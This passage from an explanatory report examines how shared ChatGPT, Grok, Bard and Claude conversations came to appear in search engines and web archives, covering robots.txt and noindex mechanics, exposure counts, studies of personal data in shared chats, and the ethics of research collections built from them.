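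Much less is publicly known about xAI's response than about OpenAI's. OpenAI named an executive, gave a reason and set a time for the change. It's unclear when xAI closed Grok's share pages to search engines, or what it told the people whose chats had been listed. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that Grok had been affected by the problem "in the past". That suggests the problem was over by then, but the evidence is weak because the article was about Claude.

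### An opt-in and a default

Later reports have tended to merge the two cases. In the same article, Fortune described the exposure of ChatGPT chats as nearly identical to Claude's and said that chatbots create links which "were automatically published and left open to search engines". This matches what Forbes reported about Grok, but not OpenAI's account of ChatGPT or Fortune's own August 2025 article on Grok, which described ChatGPT's feature as opt-in and mentioned its disclaimer.

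ChatGPT users had to share a chat and tick a box before OpenAI allowed search engines to index it, while Grok users only had to share the chat. The result was much the same for a person whose illness turned up in Google, but ChatGPT's design gave users a better chance to avoid it. A careful user could read the text under the checkbox and leave the box empty. If Forbes is right that Grok users saw no warning, even a very careful one could not have learned from the sharing process that the chat might appear in search results.

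Assuming that ChatGPT's box worked, every listed ChatGPT chat came from a user who had ticked it. Some of these users surely wanted an audience, and others misread the box or clicked without reading, though how many belong to each group is debatable. A listed Grok chat is no evidence that its user wanted strangers to read it, because the user had only asked for a link.

xAI may not have intended to publish the chats either. Bard shows how a company can do this by leaving a few lines out of a file, and Google of all companies knew what those lines were for. But Google made its mistake in the first week of a new feature and corrected it within a couple of days of Ghotra's post. By the time Forbes published its report, the press had covered the exposure of Bard's chats and then ChatGPT's, so xAI had had good reason to check its own share pages.

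### What the totals counted

The published figures differ enormously, mainly because they are counts of different things.

| Figure | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 464 | Google's results for shared Bard chats in September 2023 | ThreatDown |
| Nearly 4,500 | Google's results for shared ChatGPT chats in late July 2025 | Fast Company |
| Tens of thousands | ChatGPT links that disappeared from search results after OpenAI's request | Growtika |
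| Nearly 100,000 | Indexed ChatGPT chats that a researcher had copied | 404 Media |
| More than 370,000 | Grok chats that Google had indexed by August 2025 | eWeek, relaying Forbes |

The ChatGPT figures fit together fairly well. Fast Company's reporter ran one search and found "nearly 4,500" chats, a total the magazine itself thought too low. Fortune and others later changed this to "over 4,500". The largest figure, nearly 100,000, comes from a researcher who used a program to copy the chats in bulk. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, users had set these conversations to share publicly and Google had indexed them. This is the best of the three figures, because a collection of chats is better evidence of scale than a total at the top of a results page. Growtika's "tens of thousands" is compatible with it, but the agency doesn't explain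 how it counted.

CPO Magazine attributes the figure of 100,000 to Fast Company, but Fast Company's own report contains only the smaller figure. The 100,000 is also easy to confuse with Growtika's figure of more than 100,000 ChatGPT chats saved by the Internet Archive. The archive's collection is separate from Google's index and could include share pages that Google never listed and lack others that it did.

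Google's totals are rough estimates, and they can change quickly. While Search Engine Roundtable was preparing its story on Bard, the number of listed chats doubled overnight. It's hard to tell from outside whether Google had indexed that many more pages or its estimate had jumped.

Publishing shared chats by default, as Grok did, very likely exposes more people than asking them to tick a box, as ChatGPT did, because some users will always leave the box empty. Google listed more than 80 times as many Grok chats as Fast Company found for ChatGPT, and nearly four times as many as the researcher scraped, even though ChatGPT was much more popular, with almost 700 million weekly users according to Fortune. But we can't tell from these totals how much difference the checkbox made.

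Neither company seems to have published how many chats people shared on its service, so we can't calculate what fraction reached Google. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT users created 10 million share links while the option existed and that Google listed 100,000 of the chats. Then about 1 in 100 would have ended up in Google. If users had created only 200,000 links, half would have ended up there, and the checkbox would seem to have offered almost no protection. The published totals are compatible with either scenario.

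The periods also differ. ChatGPT's option lasted from about the end of April to the end of July 2025, but nobody outside xAI seems to know exactly how long Grok's pages had been open to search engines. The two services also have different users, who may share for different reasons. Someone who gets Grok to insult a politician probably wants people to see it, while someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a CV may want to show it to one friend. A proper experiment would show the checkbox to a random half of a single chatbot's users, publish the other half's shared chats by default, and compare the results, but an ethics committee would probably not approve it.

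Google had listed several times as many Grok chats as ChatGPT chats, but a collection drawn from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine contains about seven times as many from ChatGPT as from Grok. To build it, the ShareChat researchers searched the archive for addresses that matched each chatbot's share-link pattern, then opened the pages and saved the conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study that uses the collection, reports 94,086 ChatGPT conversations and 13,149 Grok conversations after filtering by language.

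A ChatGPT chat could be missing from Google's results but still be in ShareChat if the user left the checkbox empty and posted the link on Reddit. ShareChat covers April 2023 to October 2025, including two years when OpenAI offered share links but not yet the checkbox. The archive also has its own ways of finding pages, and it can save a page that carries noindex, which only affects search listings.

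## Why did Claude's shared chats appear in search although crawlers were told to keep out?

Anthropic used its robots.txt file to tell crawlers not to visit any shared Claude chat, a precaution Google forgot when it launched Bard's share links. WIRED found an archived copy of the file showing that the rule already existed in September 2025. Google and Bing listed hundreds of the chats anyway, that month and again in July 2026.

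The crawlers may well have obeyed the rule both times, because a search engine can list a page without reading it.

### How a search engine lists a page it hasn't read

Suppose Ruth had used Claude in the summer of 2025, and Ellen had pasted the link into the forum for small businesses. Google could have listed the chat like this:

1. Google's crawler reads the forum thread and finds the address of Ruth's chat in Ellen's post.
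2. Before fetching the chat, the crawler checks the robots.txt file on Claude's website, which puts all shared chats off limits.
3. The crawler obeys and doesn't fetch the page. Google therefore doesn't know what Ruth wrote, and it can't see a noindex instruction on the page either.
4. Google still knows that the address exists and that a forum links to it, so it may add the bare address to its index.
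5. Somebody searches Google for Claude's share links, sees Ruth's in the list and clicks on it. The chat opens, because robots.txt applies to crawlers and not to people with browsers.

Listing a page without reading it can still be useful to searchers. A site can block crawlers from its pages just to reduce the load on its servers, and people who search for those pages by name will still want to find them.

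A site owner can use robots.txt, noindex, both or neither, with these results:

| | Page without noindex | Page with noindex |
|---|---|---|
| Open to crawlers | The search engine reads the page and can list it with a title and an extract. | The search engine reads the page, finds the instruction and leaves the page out of its results. |
| Blocked by robots.txt | The search engine doesn't read the page, but can list the bare address if it finds a link elsewhere. | The search engine never sees the noindex instruction, so it can still list the bare address. |

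Adding noindex to a page that Google's crawler is blocked from reading has no effect on Google, although a careful engineer might use both to be safe. Martin Splitt of Google recommends against combining them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*. Gabe, the consultant who advised the Bard team in 2023, had warned about the same combination in a post that The SEO Doctors (2023) reproduced. To keep shared chats out of Google's results reliably, Anthropic would have had to let Google's crawler read them.

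The advice for site owners can be confusing. According to WIRED's summary of Bing's documentation, developers can block Bing's crawler with robots.txt but should also put noindex on individual pages. Someone who followed this literally would use both on the same page, which Splitt warns against, though WIRED may have merged two separate pieces of advice. WIRED also wrote that Google "ignores" robots.txt if other sites link to a page that has no noindex. "Ignores" is too strong, because Google can list the page's address without fetching the page.

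Opening the chats to every crawler would have exposed them to some that ignore noindex and others that collect text to train AI. WIRED reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI use robots.txt to keep competitors' crawlers off their chatbots' websites. But a robots.txt file can set different rules for different crawlers, so Anthropic could have admitted the large search engines and kept the rest out. When Search Engine Journal checked, Anthropic's file had no separate rules for Google's search crawler.

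### September 2025

Martin reported on 8 September 2025 that Google had indexed just under 600 Claude conversations, by Google's estimate. Some came from Anthropic's staff, who had asked Claude to make apps and games, including a comedy set in the company's office. Others came from people who had used Claude for work, and these contained colleagues' names and email addresses. The results disappeared from Google the same day.

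Anthropic's spokesman, Gabby Curtis, told Martin that the chats were visible on Google and Bing only because users had posted the links online. Curtis added that Anthropic gave search engines no sitemap of shared chats and blocked them from crawling its site. These claims are consistent with the chats appearing in search, because Google can list a page it is blocked from crawling if a public page links to it. But a user identifiable from one of the chats told Martin they had not posted it.

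### July 2026

On the last weekend of July 2026, a user of a Reddit forum about Claude pointed out that a Google site search would list shared Claude chats, as similar searches had done for Bard and ChatGPT chats. According to Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026), the search returned many conversations that users had chosen to share only with particular people. The news spread to X, and by Monday 27 July much of the technology press was covering it, including 404 Media in *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google*.

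The reports differ widely on how many chats there were:

- The BBC, in a report reprinted by Hiru News, found more than 200 conversations on at least 25 pages of search results.
- The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* said that Reddit users had found thousands.
- WIRED saw "about 612 results" on Bing after the chats had gone from Google.
- TechCrunch's *Your Claude shared chats and Artifacts may have ended up on Google* wrote of "an untold number" of chats and artifacts.

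The BBC's figure is probably the safest minimum. The BBC seems to have paged through the list, since 25 pages with about ten results each would hold some 250 chats. The Decoder doesn't explain its "thousands", which may have been a search engine's estimate. Bing's total is close to Google's from the previous September, and some of the chats may have been the same, if Bing had never dropped them. But they can't all have been left over from 2025, because the BBC found conversations only weeks old.

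The chats soon disappeared from Google, though reports differ on when. Android Authority says the search stopped returning the same results shortly after the Reddit thread gained attention, but that the technology site ZDNet still found some chats on Monday morning. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote that day in *A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online* that the chats were still searchable, while Axios could no longer find any that afternoon. The reporters may have searched at different times.

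The chats stayed visible longer on Bing and Brave than on Google, according to The Decoder. This fits the BBC's guess that Anthropic had used Google's page-removal tools for site owners. Google told Android Authority that owners can have addresses removed quickly, but such a removal would not have affected other search engines. A new noindex instruction is a much less likely explanation for the quick disappearance from Google, because Google couldn't have read one while Anthropic's robots.txt file blocked the pages, as it still did on Monday.

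Removal requests would also explain why the problem came back. They clear addresses that a search engine has already listed, but don't stop it from listing others later. If Anthropic only asked for removal in September 2025 and left the block on crawlers in place, Google could have kept finding and listing new links from public posts. This explanation requires no new fault or policy change at either company, but nobody outside the two companies seems to have confirmed it.

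### Artifacts took a simpler route

Claude's artifacts also appeared in search results in July 2026, but robots.txt didn't block crawlers from reading them. Search Engine Journal found that Anthropic's file didn't mention the part of the website where published artifacts are kept, so Google was free to read them. The Decoder found that searching Claude's website with an added search term turned up many artifacts, as you would expect if Google had read the pages. Search Engine Journal did not check whether the artifacts carried noindex.

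Users also got a clearer warning about artifacts than about chats. Harrison Dupré quotes a notice that a published artifact would be "accessible to anyone on the internet and potentially visible in search engine results". In the sharing window for chats, Anthropic told users that the link was public and that anyone with it could view the chat, but didn't mention search engines.

Some of the artifacts were personal websites and small apps that people probably wanted others to find. But Harrison Dupré also saw many documents that seemed meant for a company or a few people. An employee could easily miss the difference between the two warnings, especially when sharing a chat and a document from the same conversation.

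*Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw* (Ancell, 2026) reports that developers and users had built websites displaying large numbers of published artifacts, and suggests that Google and Bing may have found artifacts by crawling those sites. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because each site would give crawlers many links to follow. It would also mean that an artifact could reach Google without its maker posting the link anywhere.

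The artifacts stayed in Google's results longer than the chats did. Axios could still find them on Monday afternoon, and in August Mishcon de Reya noted that a Google search limited to published artifacts still returned a list. Anthropic may have left them there on purpose, since it had warned users that this could happen.

### Did the chats carry noindex?

Press reports seem to contradict each other on whether the shared chats carried a noindex instruction. WIRED found no noindex tag in a sample of the exposed chats, and The Decoder also reported that the tag was apparently missing. But when Search Engine Journal requested a shared chat from Anthropic's server on 27 July, the reply included "x-robots-tag: none", which Google treats as noindex and nofollow together. Daniel J. Glover, an independent IT consultant, had reported the same conflict with robots.txt a day earlier.

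Both findings can be right, because a noindex instruction can be in the page's code or in the HTTP header, which browsers don't normally display. Search Engine Journal found the instruction in the header. WIRED mentions that headers can carry one but doesn't say whether it checked them, so it may have looked only at the code.

The other possibility is that Anthropic added the header that weekend, after WIRED had looked. This fits less well, because WIRED wrote that the tag was still missing after the chats had disappeared from Google. If WIRED had also checked the headers then, it should have found the one Glover had already seen.

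WIRED's observation is therefore good evidence that the pages' code contained no noindex tag. Search Engine Journal's observation shows that a noindex header existed by 27 July, but the article says its author couldn't find out whether the header was there before the weekend, or what Anthropic's server sent when Google first discovered the links. Search Engine Journal also sent a request that claimed to come from Google's crawler and got the same header. This is a useful check, though a server can sometimes tell a real Google crawler from an imitation.

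The age of the header probably made no difference to Google's results. If the robots.txt block was there throughout, Google couldn't read a noindex instruction in either the header or the page's HTML, so the chats could still be listed. The header's age matters more for judging Anthropic. If the header was already old, the company had tried two protections without noticing that one disabled the other. If it was new, Anthropic had waited at least ten months after Martin's report to add a fix, which Google couldn't see.

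### What a search result could show

When Google hasn't read a page, its listing normally has no extract, but it can show the address and perhaps a title based on the words other sites use to link to the page. If Google obeyed the block, a supplier who searched for the name of Ruth's bakery would probably not have found her Claude chat, unless Ellen had put the name in the text of the link. Strangers would mostly have found it the way Reddit's users found the others, by searching Google for every address that began with Claude's share address.

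That would make a blocked page harder to find than a Grok or ChatGPT chat that Google was allowed to read. But it offers little protection once somebody publishes a search that lists the chats, because anyone can then open them one by one without already knowing Ruth's name.

A search result that previewed sentences from the conversation would be evidence that the search engine had obtained the text. It might have read the page before the block existed, ignored the block, or found a copy on another website. WIRED and Search Engine Journal examined the chat pages and the rules for crawlers but don't describe what the search results looked like. Their findings explain how Google could list the addresses, but they don't rule out that some search engine had also read a few of the chats.

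### The user who denied posting the link

Anthropic claimed that the chats were in search results only because users had posted the links. The main evidence against this is one user's statement to Martin that they had not posted their work conversation online. Harrison Dupré raised the same user's denial again in 2026, so it doesn't count as a second case.

One person's memory is not strong evidence, and people do forget where they have pasted a link. The denial could also be true if somebody else posted the link. Ruth never posted hers, and might have been just as puzzled to find it in Google. A colleague might have put the link to a work chat in a project log or task list without realising that the page was public. Anthropic's current help page warns users that someone they sent the link to may post it.

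It is harder to explain how Google could find an address that nobody had posted. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* criticised WIRED for not reporting whether Anthropic or its users had led search engines to the links. Anthropic denies giving search engines a sitemap of shared chats, and no report shows otherwise. The remaining possibility is that Google found a link somewhere on the web, and the W3C's list of ways secret addresses leak suggests how one might get there. For example, a browser plug-in could have collected the address, or a script from another company could have passed it on. These are conjectures, and nobody has traced the indexing of a Claude chat to either.

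Web archives are another possible source of the links. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported that a researcher had found Claude chats readable on the Internet Archive. Share links therefore reach third parties in large numbers, and a crawler could find them through a public list made from such a collection. But the archive may have found many of the links in public posts, in which case it wouldn't explain how a crawler found a chat that nobody had posted.

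The small number of listed chats supports Anthropic's account. If the company had given its share links to Google by mistake, or if every user's browser were leaking them, Google would probably have listed far more than a few hundred, as it did with Grok. This isn't conclusive, because we don't know how many Claude chats people had shared, and Google doesn't have to list every blocked address it knows. Still, most of the listed chats probably came from links that someone had posted.

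Google's own crawler found the links, so Google should be able to say more. But it told Android Authority only that the links "may" have been posted on social media or forums.

### What the companies said

In July 2026, Anthropic gave much the same statement to several news outlets. It said that users control whether they share their chats, that it does not give search engines directories or sitemaps of shared chats, and that the links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It also warned that third-party services may archive a shared chat, like any other public page. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic also told TechCrunch that links sent in private messages would not be indexed.

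Anthropic was right that nobody could guess the links, and the reports don't suggest that anyone did. But when Ruth chose to share her chat by sending Ellen the link, she probably didn't think she was also choosing to make it discoverable. Anthropic's statement also doesn't explain why the pages had a noindex header that Google was blocked from reading, as Search Engine Journal pointed out.

Google responded that no search engine controls which pages are public, but that it gives site owners clear controls over crawling and indexing and "we always respect those directives". The claim about respecting directives is accurate if Google never fetched the blocked chats. The claim that the controls are clear is more doubtful, since Google's own Bard team had relied on robots.txt to hide shared chats in 2023.

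Anthropic's description of its protections has changed. In September 2025, Curtis told Martin that the company did not share sitemaps with search engines and "actively block[ed] them from crawling our site". The statement Nolan received in July 2026 repeats most of that sentence but omits the claim about blocking. On its undated help page, Anthropic now presents noindex as the standard way to keep a page out of search results and does not mention robots.txt.

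According to the same help page, search engines drop pages with noindex when they next crawl them. That works for Google only if its crawler can read the pages, so Anthropic has probably removed the block or made an exception for search engines. If it hasn't, Claude links that people post on forums could still appear in Google's results.

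## What was in the exposed chats, and can they be withdrawn?

Providers got most shared chats removed from Google within days of the press reports, but a page that no longer appears in search results can still be open. Suppose Ruth finds out that strangers have been reading about her bakery and her illness, and wants the chat gone. She can do part of this herself in a few minutes, but for the rest she depends on search engines, archives and researchers, some of whom she has never heard of.

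### Four ways to withdraw a chat

| Action | Who can do it | What it achieves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting the page | The provider, usually with the search engine's help | Strangers can't find the page through that search engine | The page, which still opens for anyone with the address |
| Switching off the share link | The user, or the provider | The page stops opening | The conversation in the user's account, and other people's copies |
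| Deleting the conversation | The user | The conversation leaves the account, and on ChatGPT the share link stops working too | Other people's copies |
| Removing a copy | Whoever holds that copy | That copy is gone | Everybody else's copies |

Removing a chat from search results is easily confused with removing its shared link. While OpenAI was clearing search results in August 2025, users still had to remove their shared links themselves, and Windows Central explained how. The sharing window that Willison preserved included a notice that users could manage their shared chats in the settings, so Growtika's complaint that they had "no way to revoke" the exposure is too strong. But Growtika was right that users got no alert and no count of visitors, so most had no reason to check.

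OpenAI was probably right to still let search engines crawl the share pages, since Google had to read them to find the new noindex instruction. Growtika also thought this was an oversight.

Few people seem to have switched off their links. In August 2025, after the story had broken, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) tried to collect the conversations behind 102,683 ChatGPT share links and retrieved 88,733 (86%). Some of the failures were technical or resulted from changes at OpenAI, so users had probably withdrawn fewer than one in seven. Their paper, *Chatbot Confessions*, reports that the collected links have since stopped working because the providers changed their sharing systems or removed old shared chats. By then, other people had copied the conversations.

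### The copies in the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages so that people can read them after the originals change or disappear. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that Henk van Ess and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations there while OpenAI was removing shared chats from Google's results. It adds that the archived copies still opened when the original links no longer worked.

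Other chatbots had the same problem. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported a similar find by another researcher. A blog post from about the same time, julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025), counts 143,142 archived share links from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Copilot, Mistral and Qwen. The blogger may well be the researcher in 404 Media's story, although the totals differ. According to the post, Google had never indexed the shared chats of several of these services. A chat could therefore be in the archive without ever having appeared in Google.

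Adding these totals together would count many chats more than once, because everyone searched the same archive within a few days. Many of the nearly 100,000 indexed chats in 404 Media's earlier story were probably in that archive too.

Van Ess asked Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, about removing the chats. Graham said the archive had not received any large-scale request to exclude ChatGPT's share links. If OpenAI asked, he said, "we would probably honor that request". Digital Digging also contacted OpenAI and got no reply. Graham's answer doesn't cover what would happen if Ruth asked for her own page to be removed, or whether excluding an address deletes the copy or only hides it from the public.

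Growtika notes that some users may want their chats preserved, which is an argument against a mass request. OpenAI could have compromised by asking the archive to exclude only the chats whose links users had since deleted, because those users had already made clear that they no longer wanted to share them.

There is no sign that OpenAI ever made either request. Hakan, a journalist who covers cybersecurity, wrote in *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share* (12 December 2025) that he had about 15,000 ChatGPT share pages from the Wayback Machine. He may have downloaded them months earlier, so this is only weak evidence that the archive still offered them in December.

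The code of the archived pages also contained IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. He checked whether they belonged to the people who had written the chats, which could have made the exposure worse. When a colleague opened a shared chat through two different connections, the address in the code changed each time, so it was the reader's address. In the archived pages, the reader was almost certainly the archive's own machine.

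The data behind every archived Claude chat reviewed on julian-b.xyz included the full name of the person who had shared the chat.

### What people were asking about

*ShareChat* gives the broadest picture of what the archived chats contain. It collected 142,808 conversations before filtering them by language: 102,740 from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity (an AI search service), 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Google's Gemini and 946 from Claude. The chats are in 95 languages, with English making up 62% and Japanese 18%. The median conversation has two questions with their answers, although a few have hundreds.

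The researchers used an AI model to sort users' messages by topic. In the ChatGPT chats, 34% of messages asked for information and about 11% asked for writing help. Claude users asked for technical help more often than users of the other chatbots. Two of the researchers labelled 100 messages by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs on 82, which is good enough for a rough picture.

Overall, the topics are fairly dull, which matches what the journalists saw. Van Ess called most of the chats harmless, and the collection described by 404 Media included many requests for LinkedIn posts, alongside discussions of confidential contracts and relationship trouble. But a message's topic doesn't show how private it was. For example, a request to improve a cover letter counts as writing even if the letter has a home address at the top.

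### How many chats contained private data?

Mollaeefar and colleagues tried to measure this directly by analysing the users' messages in 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They left out the chatbots' answers. First, a simple program looked for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with placeholders. Then an AI model running on the researchers' own computer searched the messages for 44 kinds of private information, including those that depend on context, such as a mention of the user's illness.

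The model found private data in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. The share was 7% for ChatGPT and 10% for Gemini, but 37% for Copilot. Only 2,571 of the chats came from Copilot. The reason for its high share is unclear, but more of its users may have been working on office documents, which often contain names and contact details.

The study counts each disclosure separately, so one chat can contribute several. The last column converts the counts into a rate.

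| Kind of information | Times found | Per 10,000 chats |
|---|---|---|
| Location, including addresses | 3,485 | 347 |
| Names, jobs, family and other personal details | 2,217 | 221 |
| Official and account numbers | 1,030 | 103 |
| Contact details | 829 | 83 |
| Financial details | 447 | 45 |
| Health | 327 | 33 |
| Passwords and access keys | 250 | 25 |

The researchers rated about three quarters of the disclosures low-risk, such as a city mentioned with nothing else to identify the person. They rated 1,984 high-risk, typically a name or email address together with something sensitive. Another 247 were critical, including working passwords, information about children and health records of identifiable people. Together, the high-risk and critical disclosures come to a little over two for every 100 chats.

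Fortune wrote in August 2025 that the ChatGPT conversations in Google's results had no directly identifying information, though some had details that could help reveal the user. This may have been true of the chats Fast Company looked at, but it can't be true of shared chats in general if hundreds contain names, phone numbers or email addresses.

The figure of 8.1% is probably too low. To test the model, three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations and found private data in 100. The model had caught 69 of those. It missed many jobs and employers, which can identify someone when combined with other details. But it flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, mostly because it counted a city name alone as private. This makes the location figure, the largest in the table, the least reliable.

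The test also suggests that the 8.1% figure may be much too low. The model had classified 117 of the 200 conversations as free of private data, but the experts found private data in 31 of those. If the model missed private data at that rate throughout the collection, the true share would be nearly a third. That estimate may be unreliable, though, because the researchers chose the 200 to include chats both with and without private data, which may have made the sample unrepresentative.

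Private data turned up more often in long conversations. Of the 2,036 chats too long for the model to read in one piece, 20% contained private data, and 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter of the conversation. The researchers suggest that people may open up as they grow comfortable with the chatbot. They also accept a simpler explanation, that someone solving a problem often gives the background first and the specific details later. The method may account for some of the higher rate in long chats, because the model checked each one in pieces and counted the whole chat if it flagged any piece, which gave longer chats more chances of a false alarm.

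### Which chats ended up in the collections

These figures describe only the chats that were collected, not chatbot conversations in general. A chat had to meet at least three conditions to be in a collection. The user had to share it, the archive or a search engine had to find the link, and usually the page still had to open when the researchers visited it. Ruth's chat might have been collected because Ellen posted the link on a forum. If Ellen had kept the link to herself, the chat would probably be in none of the collections, even though Ruth would have shared the same text.

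The first filter should make the collections tamer than everyday use, because people mostly share chats they are happy for others to read. The ShareChat paper makes this point and cites the low rate of abusive language. An automated tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, against 6.05% in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to be recorded in return for free access. The comparison is imperfect because WildChat's users were anonymous, which may have made them behave worse.

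A better comparison is with the full ChatGPT histories that people donate to researchers, which include chats they never shared. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35% of such conversations, and in more than half of those about health or mental health. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.2 million user messages. Both figures are more than four times the 8.1% for shared chats.

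Studies have found health information far more often in donated conversations than in shared chats. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 179,057 donated conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found personal health data in 21%. Mollaeefar and colleagues found a health disclosure in about one in 300 shared chats.

People surely hesitate to share chats about their symptoms, but probably less than the gap between the studies suggests. Zaman and Hoque counted diet, exercise and sleep habits as health data. The other study's categories were conditions, medication and medical records, which would mostly leave those habits out. Zaman and Hoque also chose countries where many people have trouble seeing a doctor and turn to a chatbot instead. The two studies used different AI models and instructions, too, so we can't say how much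 of the gap comes from people holding back.

Mollaeefar and colleagues conclude that private conversations probably contain more personal data than the shared ones they studied. This seems right, and it means a break-in that exposed everyone's chat history would be considerably worse than the exposures of 2025 and 2026. Their finding doesn't show how often people send sensitive chats to a friend, because the collections largely lack chats whose links stayed in private messages.

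### People who were only mentioned

When Ruth chose to press "Share", she also shared that her two employees may lose their jobs, and they had no part in that choice. If she had asked the chatbot how to handle the one who is always late, the snapshot would include that too.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who were mentioned in the exposed chats but didn't take part in them. Mollaeefar and colleagues found 1,492 names, a total that mixes users' own names with other people's. Such mentions must still be common, given how often people ask for advice about a boss, a partner or a child.

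In one chat reported by Digital Digging, a user who claimed to be a company's lawyer asked how to pay an indigenous group as little as possible for land the company wanted. If the claim was true, the indigenous group was the most affected by the chat but had no part in it, and had good reason to want to read it. But the user may also have been a student with an assignment or someone testing the chatbot. The same doubt applies to many of the confessions that journalists quoted. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* reports that a sample of messages included riddles written in the first person, which tell us nothing about the writer.

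Someone who is only mentioned in a chat can't switch off the link or delete the conversation. They can ask OpenAI to remove personal data about them from ChatGPT, but OpenAI asks for links to the specific chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. One of Ruth's employees would first have to find out that the chat existed, and it's unclear whether OpenAI would then take down a page that another user had shared. The simplest solution would be to ask Ruth to remove it, though that is awkward if the employee learned about the closure from the chat.

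### Has anyone come to harm?

No published report seems to document an identifiable person who lost a job, money or a relationship because of one of these chats. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of problems involving AI, has an entry on the archived and indexed chats. A program classified the entry as a compromise of privacy, which describes the type of risk and is not evidence that a particular person was harmed.

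The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. People whose secrets have come out have good reason not to tell a reporter, and an applicant who is turned down for a job rarely learns what the employer found online. Strangers could identify some of the users, because a Forbes journalist traced and contacted one from a shared Claude chat.

Some users risked more than embarrassment. Van Ess describes a person in an authoritarian country who had ChatGPT write a story mocking the president, and he believes a reader could identify that person from the context. The archived copy remains a danger to them for as long as the government is a threat.

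Exposed passwords and keys are a more ordinary risk. The blogger found identifiers for Amazon cloud accounts and a token for Replicate, a service that runs AI models. A stranger with a working token may be able to run programs at the owner's expense. An Amazon identifier is useless without its secret key, and the post doesn't report whether any of the credentials worked. Unlike someone whose diagnosis was exposed, the owner of a password or key can also limit the harm by cancelling it.

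### Should researchers use the chats?

The people who collected these chats disagree about what they may do with them. The ShareChat researchers, who had approval from a university ethics board, argue that users "voluntarily generated and shared" the links and that collecting them involved no break-in. They have published the conversations with personal data removed, under a licence that permits only non-commercial research and forbids trying to identify anyone. They are still adding newly shared chats.

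Mollaeefar and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar material. They accept that the chats became public only after users had acted, but take the public outcry as a sign that many users hadn't understood what they were doing. They therefore treated every conversation as confidential. They processed the text only on their own machines, read only the 200 test conversations themselves, and published no extracts. They also withheld the details of how they found the links and promised to delete the whole collection after publication. They admit that this prevents anyone else from checking their results against the original chats.

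ShareChat's argument relies too heavily on the word "voluntarily". Ruth voluntarily made a link for her sister, but that is not the same as volunteering for a research collection. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. It's hard to believe that most of them would accept an ethics board's approval in place of their own.

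A better argument for ShareChat is that people in collections like WildChat know they are being recorded and may behave differently. Chats that people shared for their own reasons are closer to normal use, even if they are a skewed sample of it. And since the originals were already in the Internet Archive, a careful collection with the names removed exposes people less than the archive does.

How much personal data remains depends on the filtering. The researchers used a program called Presidio to replace names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with a marker, and dropped conversations that were mostly in languages it couldn't handle. An AI model then checked 1.3 million messages and flagged about 5% as possibly still containing personal data. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged messages, only 3.7% contained any. If that rate holds for all 63,504 flagged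 messages, Presidio missed personal data in about 2,300 of them. The team removed at least some messages before release because of such concerns.

This review covered only flagged messages, so it can't show how many disclosures both the program and the model missed. Even with all names removed, a chat about the only bakery in a small town, whose owner is ill and has two employees, would identify Ruth to her neighbours. Mollaeefar and colleagues cite earlier work that found many such disclosures left in WildChat after a similar clean-up. *ShareChat* also notes that the original addresses of the conversations it dropped because of their language "remain available to future researchers". Anyone who opened one would presumably see the full text, if the page still worked.

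Once researchers publish a collection, others use it for their own purposes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* uses nearly 45,000 ShareChat conversations to study how often people question a chatbot's answers. This use is harmless, and the paper's readers would learn nothing about Ruth. But each new user of the collection may hold another copy of her chat, and the licence relies largely on those users to follow its terms.

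ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, shows how difficult a recall can be. Its creators withdrew it because it contained social security numbers and other personal data, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Yet the ShareChat paper still lists it among the existing public datasets, with statistics for 94,145 conversations. The statistics may come from an earlier paper or from a copy that somebody kept.

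## Did people misunderstand what they were sharing?

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all pointed out that users pressed the buttons that made these chats public, but we can't tell from a click what the person expected to happen.

Imagine that Ruth used ChatGPT in June 2025, ticked the box in the sharing window and later found her chat in Google. She may have read the text beside the box and misunderstood who would see the chat. She may have ticked it without reading. Or she may have wanted other bakers to find her story. The page in Google looks the same in each case, so to choose between these explanations we'd need to know how Ruth would answer a question, or what she would do next:

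| Explanation | If someone asks her who can read the chat | When she learns that strangers can read it | If the provider words the notice better |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misread the audience | She gives a definite but wrong answer, such as "my sister" | She is surprised and takes it down | She probably gets it right |
| She didn't read the notice | She guesses, and can't remember what the notice said | She is surprised and takes it down | She makes the same mistake, unless something interrupts her |
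| She meant to publish | She says "anyone" | She leaves it up | She shares it as before |

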